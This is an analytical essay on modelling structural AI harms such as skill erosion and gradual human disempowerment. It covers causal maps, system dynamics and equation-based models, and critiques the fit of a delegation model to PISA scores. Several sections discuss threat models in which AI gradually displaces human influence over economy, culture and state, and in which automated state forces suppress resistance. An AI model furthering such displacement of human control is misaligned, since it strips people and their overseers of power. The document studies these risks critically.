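# Can any model capture the emergent structural harms of AI?

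## What are emergent structural harms, and what would it mean to capture one in a model?

A structural harm from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how the technology changes incentives, institutions and relations of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. The harm is emergent if it results from the interaction of many parts and is not evident from any part alone. For example, each member of a profession might sensibly leave work to software, until no one in the profession remembers how to do it. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can model such harms, in large part because they expect different things from a model.

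### Accidents, misuse and structure

For some years, writers on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a working system to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both perspectives tend to stop at the last step in the causal chain, the careless engineer or the malicious user. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. They give the example of the railways in 1914. On one reading, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped to start and widen the First World War. Historians still dispute that reading, but it illustrates how a technology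 could do enormous damage even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

They also offer a rough test. If better behaviour by one person would have removed most of the danger, the accident and misuse perspectives are enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. Real cases can be hard to sort this way, because commercial pressure can lie behind what looks like an accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared jerky stops would make the car look bad beside its rivals.

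The three-way split has lasted, though some of the names have changed. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not want) and systemic risk (risks that no single actor intends). They admit that many documented risks do not fit into a single category.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk itself into three categories according to what comes first:

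- Structural causes. A norm or incentive already in place makes an AI hazard more likely. A company that fears its competitors releases a model before testing it properly.
- AI system causes. The technology comes first and shifts society around it. Kilian's examples include recommendation algorithms that nudge people towards more extreme material, and AI-assisted surveillance that could make hidden nuclear forces easier to find, which would weaken deterrence.
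- Harmful feedback loops. Cause and effect run in a circle. Firms hurry because their rivals hurry, governments invest because other governments do, and the public money speeds up the firms.

The first two categories adapt a pair from Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. Kilian added the loops because of their part in escalation. He concedes that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem, because whether the structure or the technology "came first" in a loop depends on where one starts to trace it. The loops therefore matter most for anyone building a model, and the other two categories mainly describe ways into them.

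### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching claim about such loops is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them openly, by voting and buying, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought to run. They suspect that the second reason matters more. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the labour, that money stops flowing mainly to workers, and their influence as consumers shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, as has happened in some oil states. Ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to each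 other can spread even if they harm the people who hold them. It is also hard to use one system to correct another, because a state that supports people who have lost their wages gains leverage over them. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently, and this can happen without any AI system plotting it. The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy rather than measurement, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes only feedback that makes things worse.

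### One harm, from the desk to the profession

Loss of skill is a smaller harm and easier to follow, partly because one firm let researchers in just after it had happened. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) interviewed accountants and managers at a Northern European company of nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. From 2008 the company used specialised software to produce its tax reports and to calculate the depreciation of fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, which local tax law makes notoriously complicated. The software did both correctly, so mistakes became rare and the tax office had few questions.

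The accountants remained legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped examining them. One recalled pasting the software's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office. The company had appointed an in-house expert to keep everyone's knowledge up to date, but another accountant remembered tuning out during the training because the software had already thought of everything. In 2015, managers replaced the software to make the IT system more uniform, without realising how much the staff depended on it. The accountants went back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do the job. The in-house expert left soon afterwards.

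The company lost the ability to check its software or to do without it, even though there was no accident or misuse. Each accountant saved time, and the managers had reasonable grounds for both decisions. Keeping a person in the loop does not help much. According to *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), AI that assists workers rather than replacing them still brings a slow and largely invisible loss of skill.

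The harm can spread from individual firms to the whole profession. Beginners learn by doing narrow, repetitive tasks, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) identifies as the tasks that firms will probably hand to AI agents first. The next generation may then be able to delegate work but not to judge the result. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) adds that this gap stays hidden until a new kind of problem requires judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to develop. Switching the AI off does not help then, because removing the system does not restore the human capacity it displaced (*AI Debris*, 2026). A single firm can hire people who have the missing skills, but if most firms have stopped training juniors, there is nobody to hire. Auditors and regulators, who recruit from the same pool, may then have to rely on AI to check AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing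 in a skill as soon as they expect a machine to take it over, which makes the machine take it over sooner.

The evidence gets weaker at each higher level. AccComp is a single firm, and its software long predates today's AI. The account of the profession is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about mechanisms and so far has no case study to support it.

### Three families of model

Modellers have three main ways to put a story like this into a form they can examine.

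The simplest is a causal map, or causal loop diagram, which joins variables with signed arrows and attaches no numbers. A plus sign means that two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. Arrows that close into a circle form a feedback loop. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, which means it amplifies any change, while one with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew such a map for AccComp. The burden of the task leads accountants to rely on the software, and reliance lightens the burden. This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing, and it is the reason everybody was pleased. But reliance also breeds complacency, which reduces careful work. Less careful work means less skill, and less skill makes the task more of a burden, so accountants rely on the software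 more. This second loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. Building a causal map requires knowledge of what affects what, usually from interviews, documents and expert judgement. The result is a list of loops, with no indication of how strong or how fast any of them is.

System dynamics models specify how strong the effects are and how fast they happen. The modeller chooses stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and writes equations for the flows that fill and drain them. Skill, for example, can be a stock that practice fills and forgetting drains. Given starting values and a rate for every flow, the model calculates how the stocks change over time, so it can show whether skill settles at a lower level or falls to zero. It usually treats the accountants as a single group with an average skill level.

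An agent-based model simulates many separate actors, each with its own circumstances and rules of behaviour, and lets them interact. Kilian recommends using such models for AI risk, with individuals, companies and states as the agents and hundreds or thousands of runs to show the range of outcomes. For example, a model might simulate a thousand firms that each decide whether to train juniors, but would each rather hire an expert whom another firm has trained. The model may produce a shortage of experts, perhaps suddenly, even though no firm intends one. Building it requires many assumptions about how firms behave. Kilian warns that too many agents and too much detail make a model useless, and that the aim is to find general principles rather than copy reality.

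### Five things "capture" can mean

To say that one of these models captures a harm may be to claim any of five things:

1. It represents the mechanism: the causes and their connections are right.
2. It fits past data: its output matches what people have already recorded.
3. It forecasts a path: it gives, in advance, roughly how much of the harm will occur and when.
4. It ranks policies: it puts possible remedies in the right order, even if its numbers are off.
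5. It gives early warning: it picks out signs that show trouble while there is still time to act.

Each claim needs its own validation, meaning a check against evidence not used to build the model. A model that captures a harm in one sense may still fail to capture it in the others.

The AccComp map plausibly represents the mechanism. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues tested it on professional accountants, who found it understandable and relevant to their work. This is some evidence for the map, though weak, because a persuasive but wrong account could pass the same test. The map is no use as a forecast. A manager who had it in 2008 would have learned that the staff's skills were at risk, but not whether they would be lost in two years or twenty.

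A model that closely fits data from one place can forecast poorly in another, as two studies of AI tools that help doctors spot growths during colonoscopy illustrate. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the tool and in 22.4% during the three months after. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced ones found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and in 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a significant change. A model that fitted the Polish figures and applied the same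 drop to Norway would have forecast a fall to about 22%, well below the 27.2% observed. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted different things, the Polish clinics still used AI routinely while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the Polish drop. The margins of error also overlap slightly, so a small loss in both countries remains possible.

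A model that can't produce a usable forecast may still rank policies. If the AccComp map is right, a monthly report that accountants must prepare by hand should protect skill better than another training session, because the report restores the practice that the software took away, and people ignore training while they rely on the software. This ranking does not depend on how fast skill fades. It could still be wrong if the map omits something important, such as what the manual work costs or how many accountants would quit over it.

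Early warning depends on tracking the right quantity. At AccComp, the obvious indicators, errors and queries from the tax office, improved while skill was declining. A monitor built on them would have given no warning until 2015, whereas occasional tests without the software would have revealed the decline. For society at large, Kilian proposes an index of structural risk that would track, among other things, how far people and organisations depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. Neither proposal has a record of correct warnings.

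### A strong thesis and a weak one

The statement that no model captures these harms can mean either that no model captures them in any of the five senses (the strong thesis) or only that no model forecasts them reliably (the weak thesis).

Several researchers who study structural harm accept something like the weak thesis but still favour modelling. Kilian thinks it unlikely that anyone could understand specific effects well enough in advance, but recommends simulation as a way to map plausible paths. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, consider the loops that may form when AI systems evaluate other AI systems. They write that forecasting the loops' "precise contours" "will likely be impossible", yet they think complexity research can show that such loops may become self-reinforcing and dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues come closer to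 the strong thesis when they warn of harms that people cannot easily conceptualise or recognise beforehand. Modellers cannot include a variable that nobody has thought of. But Kulveit and colleagues also call for indicators and early warnings, which would be pointless if the strong thesis were true.

The two claims also need different evidence. A record of forecasts would settle the weak thesis, provided that "reliably" has a benchmark, such as doing better than the assumption that next year will look like this one. A single sound counterexample would refute the strong thesis. The AccComp map is a candidate, though a defender can answer that a firm is not a society and that the researchers already knew the outcome when they drew the map. Both replies have some force. But calling the harms emergent does not prove the strong thesis. In the definition by Herbert Simon that Kolt and colleagues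 quote, working out the behaviour of a complex whole from its parts is "not a trivial matter", which means it is difficult but possible. The strong thesis therefore needs a further argument, and critics have several: that small errors grow until they overwhelm the result, that nobody can gather the knowledge a model of society would need, that people change their behaviour once they hear the forecast, and that a weak model with numbers in it misleads more than no model.

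## What do causal maps of these harms show, and what do they leave out?

The argument for gradual disempowerment is mostly an argument about loops, so it is easy to put into a causal map. Kulveit and colleagues list six directions of influence, one each way between economy and culture, economy and state, and culture and state. Companies buy media outlets and pay for election campaigns. Governments write school curricula and decide which contracts the courts will enforce. Public opinion sways voters, and it also affects which industries people are willing to work in. The list has no signs, but the surrounding argument makes most of them clear. With signs added, the main loops look like this:

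- Lobbying. AI's share of work → (+) wealth of AI firms → (+) lobbying → (−) limits on replacing people → (−) AI's share of work.
- Taxation. AI's share of work → (−) the state's reliance on taxes from workers → (+) its attention to citizens → (+) limits on replacing people → (−) AI's share of work.
- Persuasion. AI's share of work → (+) wealth of AI firms → (+) their influence over media → (+) public acceptance of AI → (+) AI's share of work.
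- Surveillance. The state's use of AI → (+) surveillance → (−) citizens' ability to organise → (+) public pressure on the government → (−) the state's use of AI.

A few of these arrows are inferences, including the last one in the surveillance loop. All four loops are reinforcing, because each has either two minus signs or none.

The map helps compare remedies. Three of the loops pass through AI's share of work, so a policy that held that share down would weaken all three. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such limits cost firms money, and that the more they cost, the harder firms will try to evade them. This adds another loop: tighter limits → (+) lost profit → (+) evasion → (−) limits. It has one minus sign, so it is a balancing loop, but it isn't beneficial here because it works against the remedy.

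The reinforcing loops could also increase human influence. If citizens won stricter limits on replacing people, AI firms would earn less and have less to spend on fighting the next set of limits. The loops alone therefore don't imply that humans lose influence. The pressure in that direction comes from outside the loops, from what Kulveit and colleagues call general incentives, the reasons that companies, governments and individuals each have to prefer AI to people. Anyone who doubts those incentives can accept every arrow above and still reject the conclusion that humans will lose influence.

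### Does the argument leave out resistance?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that these accounts leave out resistance. He examines the work of Kulveit and colleagues together with a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. In both, he argues, feedback is "exclusively" reinforcing, and people watch their own decline almost passively. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, find others who see it the same way, and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, demanding rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

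People also respond to what they expect, so the resistance could come before the technology does. Jedlička calls this the "social singularity", the point at which anticipation of advanced AI becomes powerful enough to redirect its development. That anticipation could stop the technology altogether, or people could ignore the warnings and the technology could arrive anyway.

Taken literally, the word "exclusively" is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues mention strikes, boycotts, elections, regulation, protest and revolution, as well as soldiers and police who refuse orders. They also discuss state support for people who have lost their wages, and how societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" to dangers such as online radicalisation. These are all balancing loops, and Kulveit and colleagues claim that AI weakens them. A strike has little force if software can do the strikers' jobs, an automated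 police force doesn't refuse orders, and a culture that changes faster leaves less time for antibodies to form. A causal map shows this weakening badly, because a loop that has almost stopped working looks the same as one at full power.

Jedlička's criticism is stronger on conflict. Kulveit and colleagues give revolution only a few sentences, mainly suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down. The state would need surveillance and automated forces in place before the revolt began, and they do not examine what happens if it begins earlier. Jedlička's criticism fits some later work even better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) centers on a causal chain with no counteracting force, in which public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, people delegate more to AI, they lose their own abilities,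 and they finally lose any chance to object.

But Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A failed uprising can leave the existing order stronger, and people whose living depends on AI may organise to defend it, which would add another reinforcing loop. The historical cases show that balancing loops exist, but not that they are strong enough. Jedlička does not offer his account as a predictive model, and he allows that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before a revolt interrupted it.

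Kulveit and colleagues also have a good reply to the historical cases. Much of those protests' power came from the need for the protesters' labour. If AI removes that need, the precedents rest on a condition that no longer holds. The best answer is that the need would disappear gradually, so people could act while they still had leverage. The dispute is then mainly about whether people would push back before they lost the power to do so.

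Causal maps are useful for finding where two accounts diverge. *Causal Power* (Compact Institute, 2026) does this by breaking rival AI scenarios into small claims and linking them. On its map, gradual disempowerment and the view of AI as a "normal technology", which expects adoption to lag behind invention, diverge at the claim that AI will come to favour defence over attack. The institute also splits the phrase "humans remain in the loop" into five claims: that a person has a place in the decision, gets the necessary information, has time to act, has the authority to refuse, and can make a difference by refusing. The list is useful but leaves out the skill to judge the information, which the accountants at AccComp had lost. The institute warns that its maps will omit some causal links and that a clean diagram can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports.

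Omissions like this are easier to catch when several people work on the map. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) explains that modellers choose a boundary to suit the problem they are studying, then try to include every relevant cause within it. Whoever sets the boundary decides whose concerns count as relevant. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers studied a system listed in a public register of algorithms. They drafted a map from the register and internal documents, and stakeholders then marked it up in three-hour workshops. This is practical for one algorithm because researchers can identify who is involved. Almost everyone is a stakeholder in the economy, culture and the state, but a small group will usually draw the map.

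### From stories to a simulation

One such group formed at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme that ran from January to April 2026. Its task was to map how the world might reach an international treaty pausing AI development, and to draw lessons for the campaign group PauseAI and its allies. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the group's method.

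They first tried to build the simulation directly, but the detailed pieces did not fit together, so they started again with "causal stories", plain-English accounts of how one thing leads to another. Half the team searched the research literature for evidence for and against each story, while the other half drew the stories as diagrams and looked for connections. They waited until they had a map that made sense before turning it into stocks, flows and equations. To keep the model from growing too large, they included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of the stories.

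The finished model includes the backlash that Jedlička finds missing from the gradual scenarios. In this balancing loop, more capable AI causes more harm (+), harm raises public grievance (+), grievance leads to regulation (+), and regulation slows AI (−). The model also includes a version of the lobbying loop, in which AI's growing economic weight funds campaigns against regulation. Some of the pressure for regulation is lost or delayed at each of the many steps from harm to law. The team therefore thinks that a mild-looking transparency law could matter a great deal if it sped up the government's response to incidents. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of five steps passed on 70% of the pressure, only 17% would reach the end, and removing one step would raise that to 24%.

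The model's numbers are harder to interpret. The team put everything on a scale from 0 to 1 to keep the mathematics simple. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions break down. But nobody knows what half of that would be, or how to tell whether public grievance is at 0.4 or 0.6, and the simulation will still combine such numbers. The scale also smooths out events. Grievance often follows a single disaster that fills the news, but the model uses an "incident rate", which is closer to an average. One catastrophe and a hundred minor failures could give the same average but have very different political effects.

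The team checked the model largely against its own sense of what was plausible. If a run produced an outcome that seemed absurd, they reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes a plausible result little evidence for the model, because the team had already reworked the logic behind implausible ones. They also did not run a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings across reasonable ranges to see whether the conclusions hold. They call it the natural next step and say they were limited by time and their software. Until somebody does it, their view that fast and open responses to incidents are among the most powerful levers is a hypothesis.

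They do answer a more basic criticism, reification, which is that putting a number on a vague concept makes it look settled. They reply that they experienced the opposite. When they had to make their assumptions precise enough to calculate with, they grew uncomfortable with ones they had never examined, and their list of known unknowns got longer. In their view, being specific doesn't imply being confident. They value the simulation mainly as a check on whether their ideas fit together, and care more about the causal structure it forces them to spell out.

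This answer is convincing for the people who built the model, although it is one team's account of its own work and not evidence that modelling improves reasoning in general. It is less convincing for the people who use the finished model. To keep the diagram readable, the team moved some of the logic into code, put groups of variables in collapsible folders, and displayed only some of the settings. They published documentation and invite users to change the rest. But a campaigner who moves a slider and watches the output change will not encounter most of the doubts the team had while building the model.

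### Same arrows, different outcomes

The project's most useful result may be a much smaller model, which the team built to see what it takes to stop a process that feeds on itself. The model has two quantities, a capacity that grows and a limiter that holds it back. The outcome depends on how quickly the limiter grows in response to the gap between them, compared with how quickly capacity accelerates. WillPetillo and colleagues report that capacity grows exponentially if the limiter responds more slowly than capacity accelerates, grows in a straight line if the two rates are equal, and eventually levels off if the limiter responds faster.

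The following pair of equations gives the same three outcomes. It is a reconstruction from their description, and their own equations may differ:

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = r(C − L)

Here C is capacity, L is the limiter, and C′ and L′ are the speeds at which they grow. The number a sets how fast capacity accelerates, and r sets how fast the limiter responds. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap, C − L, grows at the rate a − r. If r is smaller than a, the gap widens exponentially and capacity grows with it. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows steadily. If r is larger, the gap closes, and capacity levels off at

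C₀ + a(C₀ − L₀)/(r − a),

where C₀ and L₀ are the starting values. The reconstruction also agrees with the team's remark that the starting values and the absolute speed of growth change the scale of the graph but not its shape.

Suppose that capacity starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, and a is 0.5. The units are arbitrary.

| Limiter's response (r) | Capacity at time 2 | At time 10 | At time 30 | In the long run |
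|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 9.6 | 96 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 16 | Straight-line growth |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 5.8 | Levels off at 6 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Levels off at 3 |

A causal map of this model would be identical for every row of the table, because the signs of the links never change. It would show a reinforcing loop, in which capacity speeds up its own growth, and a balancing loop, in which capacity builds up the limiter that slows it down. The map alone can't show which loop dominates. Early data might not help much either. At time 2, a capacity that will grow forever is only about a tenth larger than one that will stop at 6, and noisy measurements could easily hide the difference.

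Delay also raises the level at which capacity settles. If the limiter did nothing until time 4 and then responded at 0.6, capacity would reach 7.4 before the limiter started and level off at about 44 instead of 6. Capacity can level off and still be dangerously high, and the equations don't specify which levels are dangerous.

Specialists in system dynamics call a loop dominant if it drives a model's behaviour. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) defines a loop, or a set of loops, as dominant if it accounts for at least half of the change in all the model's stocks over a chosen period. Applying that definition requires a simulation, because a diagram doesn't show how much the stocks change over time. *LoopX* (2019) describes software that does the calculation as a model runs and animates the diagram to show which loops are dominant. It notes that intuition is usually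 enough to explain simple systems, but that the risk of a wrong explanation rises as the feedback becomes more complex. That risk applies to a map of economy, culture and state, which is far from simple.

The small model also makes the dispute over resistance more precise. Let capacity stand for AI's hold on society and the limiter for organised resistance to it. In these terms, Jedlička argues that r, the strength of the response, is above zero and may be large, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that r falls as AI spreads. Suppose that r drops to 0.4 once capacity passes 4. In a society that starts with an r of 0.75, capacity levels off at 3, so the response never weakens. In a society that starts at 0.6, capacity at first heads for a ceiling of 6, but it passes 4 shortly after time 9, the response weakens, and capacity then grows exponentially. Both societies have the same causal map,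 and both start with a response that would have capped capacity if it had held. To tell which one resembles the real one, we would need to estimate how fast AI's hold is growing, how fast people respond, and at what point their response starts to fail.

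## What happens when the harm is written as equations?

Loss of skill is relatively easy to express in equations, because it involves few quantities and researchers have at least tried to measure them. At least three teams published such models in 2026. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert level and that the loss is practically irreversible.

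### Skill and delegation

Their model has two quantities that run from 0 to 1. H is human capability, where 1 means full competence. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. If everyone behaves alike, the two change at these speeds:

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D′ = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

The first term of the H equation describes learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). Existing knowledge speeds up learning, as algebra does for calculus, so the rate also depends on H. The factor 1 − H slows progress near mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows for some relearning from nothing, for instance through schools. The second term describes forgetting, at a rate set by β. People forget more when they delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

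In the D equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K is higher than H and less when it is lower, and γ sets how strongly they react to the gap. The second half represents peer pressure, with δ setting how strongly people copy others who delegate. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

Together the equations contain a reinforcing loop like the one at AccComp, because the less skill people have, the better the AI looks by comparison.

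A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. This system has two stable states, autonomy (H = 1, D = 0) and dependence (H = 0, D = 1). Near autonomy, delegation changes at the rate γ(K − 1), which is negative as long as K is below 1. The few people who try the AI find that they do better without it and stop using it. Near dependence, the last people who still work unaided start delegating at the rate γK + δ. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to autonomy from those that lead to dependence.

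Autonomy is stable for every K below 1, and nothing special happens to either state at K = 0.85. As K rises, the boundary between the states moves closer to autonomy, so a smaller push is enough to tip society into dependence. The boundary reaches autonomy at K = 1, and autonomy stops being stable.

### Where the 0.85 comes from

The figure comes from an agent-based version of the model. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation in their skill and delegation, let the AI fail in 5% of time steps, and ran the simulation 50 times at each level of K. For K below 0.80, average capability after 200 steps stayed above 0.8. At K = 0.85 it was 0.59, at 0.90 it was 0.16, and at 0.95 it was 0.05. They define the threshold as the value of K at which this average falls fastest. They attribute the decline to random shocks that carry individuals across the boundary before K reaches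 1.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's supplement also reports a threshold near 0.85 for the equations without noise. The threshold also depends on the starting point. All the simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. Solved from there without noise, at the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the printed equations switch from autonomy to dependence at a K of about 0.75. Starting from a skill of 0.95 with 2% of tasks delegated moves the switch to about 0.96. The paper's own code would give somewhat different values, because its simulations include scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which the printed equations omit.

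So the threshold depends on the society as well as on the AI. Two professions could adopt the same software and end up in opposite states because one started with better-trained people. Park and colleagues show that initial skill changes the outcome, but when they test how robust the threshold of about 0.85 is, they vary the rates and keep initial skill fixed.

The averages between 0 and 1 also need careful interpretation. The equations have no stable state with a capability of 0.59, so an average like that means either that some simulated people kept their skill while others lost it, or that skill was still falling when the run ended.

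### One measurement each

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β in four fields, each from a single earlier study.

| Skill | Loss | Period | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance after studying with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Spatial memory in GPS users | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
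| Pilots' situational awareness | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The model fits one adjustable rate to one measurement, so it can match any loss exactly, as a straight line could. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the value lies in using the same structure in four fields. But the formula used to calculate these rates, β = −ln(1 − loss)/time, includes only forgetting and leaves out learning and the entire delegation equation. The four studies therefore provide no evidence for the parts of the model that produce a threshold.

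Park and colleagues also infer some of the losses in skill from indirect evidence. In the aviation study, 38% of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% fall in the average pilot's capability. The navigation figure is their interpretation of a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory.

The colonoscopy figure comes from the Polish before-and-after study. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes such evidence as a "signal", useful for suggesting hypotheses. The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss among experienced doctors. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, and showed no significant change from their starting level after it was removed.

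Some trainees may even benefit from working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, reports better results in later colonoscopies among those who trained with AI. The H equation rules out such a benefit because people in the model learn nothing from a task that the AI does.

### A better fit, by a small margin

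The more serious test uses scores from PISA, the mathematics, reading and science tests that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, over seven rounds of testing. Park and colleagues fitted only the H equation to these scores. In place of D they used the spread of smartphones and mobile internet, from under 5% of people to 90%. The fitted equation accounts for 92% of the variation in the scores.

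They then compared it with three simpler curves: a straight line, exponential decay and logistic decay, which is an S-shaped decline. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability the model assigns to the observed data at its best-fitting parameter values. A lower AIC is better. AIC favors a close fit but penalizes each parameter, since a model with enough parameters can fit anything. Only differences in AIC are meaningful. If one model's AIC is Δ higher than another's, its support relative to the other is e^(−Δ/2).

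The H equation had the lowest AIC. Logistic decay was 1.7 higher, the straight line 4.4 and exponential decay 4.6. A difference of 1.7 means logistic decay has 43% as much support as the H equation. By a common rule of thumb, differences below 2 are too small to choose between models. The comparison also slightly favoured the H equation, because it used the smartphone figures and the other curves used only the date.

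The two leading models make very different predictions. Under logistic decay, skill declines gradually as AI improves and recovers when the AI is removed, whereas in the full model it drops sharply at the threshold and stays low. Seven scores from a period of mild decline are hardly enough to tell which model is right.

The fit doesn't test the cliff. At any fixed level of delegation, skill in the H equation returns to a single resting level from above or below. The cliff appears only when delegation responds to skill, which the D equation describes, and Park and colleagues did not fit that equation to any of these data. They write in their discussion that the evidence "supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions".

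Even the parameters are uncertain. The model fits the OECD average equally well with any learning rate α from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentifiable, meaning that the data can't determine its value. This matters because α sets how fast people recover in the model.

To estimate it more precisely, Park and colleagues used 102 scores from 15 countries, where internet use spread at different times. This gave an α of 0.013, with a range of 0.008 to 0.038, and a β of 0.004. They report that their H equation needs only 3 parameters, against 16 for exponential decay, and so has a better BIC (521 against 547). BIC is similar to AIC but penalizes each parameter more. But the count of 3 appears to leave out each country's starting level. Countries' scores differed widely in 2003, and shared rates of learning and forgetting cannot explain that, so the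 starting levels must come from the data. The exponential curve's count includes its 15 starting levels. Counting the same number for the H equation would add about 69 points to its BIC and make it worse than the exponential curve's, unless fitting those levels freely also improved the equation's fit a great deal.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* has since reported that average mathematics scores fell another 9 points, to 463. The fitted equation can't produce a fall that large. Even if students delegated everything and learned nothing, forgetting at 0.004 a year would take less than 6 points off a score of 472 in three years. (The paper doesn't give the unit of time, but a yearly rate is the one that fits the earlier decline.) A straight line from 2003 to 2022 also implies too small a fall, of 4 or 5 points.

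The pattern across countries is mixed. Sweden lost 18 points and Finland 15, while Türkiye gained 8, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that countries with more internet use declined faster. But Estonia and the United States, where internet use is also high, lost only 2 points each, and the United Arab Emirates gained 21. Average science scores did not change significantly, which doesn't fit well with any claim that technology reduces ability in general.

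The scores also don't isolate the effect of AI. The steepest drop in mathematics, 15 points, came between 2018 and 2022, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). That period included the pandemic and ended before chatbots were in wide use. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that by 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD (2026) found that students who said they did not use AI to draft their written assignments scored higher than those who did. This could be because using AI weakens students' skills or because weaker students tend to use it more.

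### Does dependence have to be permanent?

The claim that dependence is irreversible combines two ideas. The first is that skill would return very slowly even if the AI disappeared. Park and colleagues write that a society delegating for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and their supplement estimates 2,000 time units to get from no skill to half of full capability. Solving their equation with no delegation and their baseline rates gives about 92 units, because each bit of regained skill speeds up the next. Losing half of one's skill under full delegation takes about 23 units, so on these numbers recovery is about four times slower than loss. That is serious, but it doesn't support the claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

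The other idea is that people would never choose to take their tasks back. That idea comes entirely from the D equation, in which delegation depends on how good the AI is and on what other people do. Nobody in the model reacts to the loss of skill itself.

A small variation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on that. Suppose that people delegate less when they see skill disappearing. Adding the term −μ(1 − H)D(1 − D) to the delegation equation gives

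D′ = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD − μ(1 − H)]

Here 1 − H is the skill that people have lost, and μ is how strongly they respond to losing it. Near dependence, H is almost 0 and D is almost 1, so the bracket comes to γK + δ − μ. While this is positive, the last few people who work unaided go on to delegate, and dependence is stable. Once μ exceeds γK + δ, people begin taking tasks back, and dependence is no longer stable.

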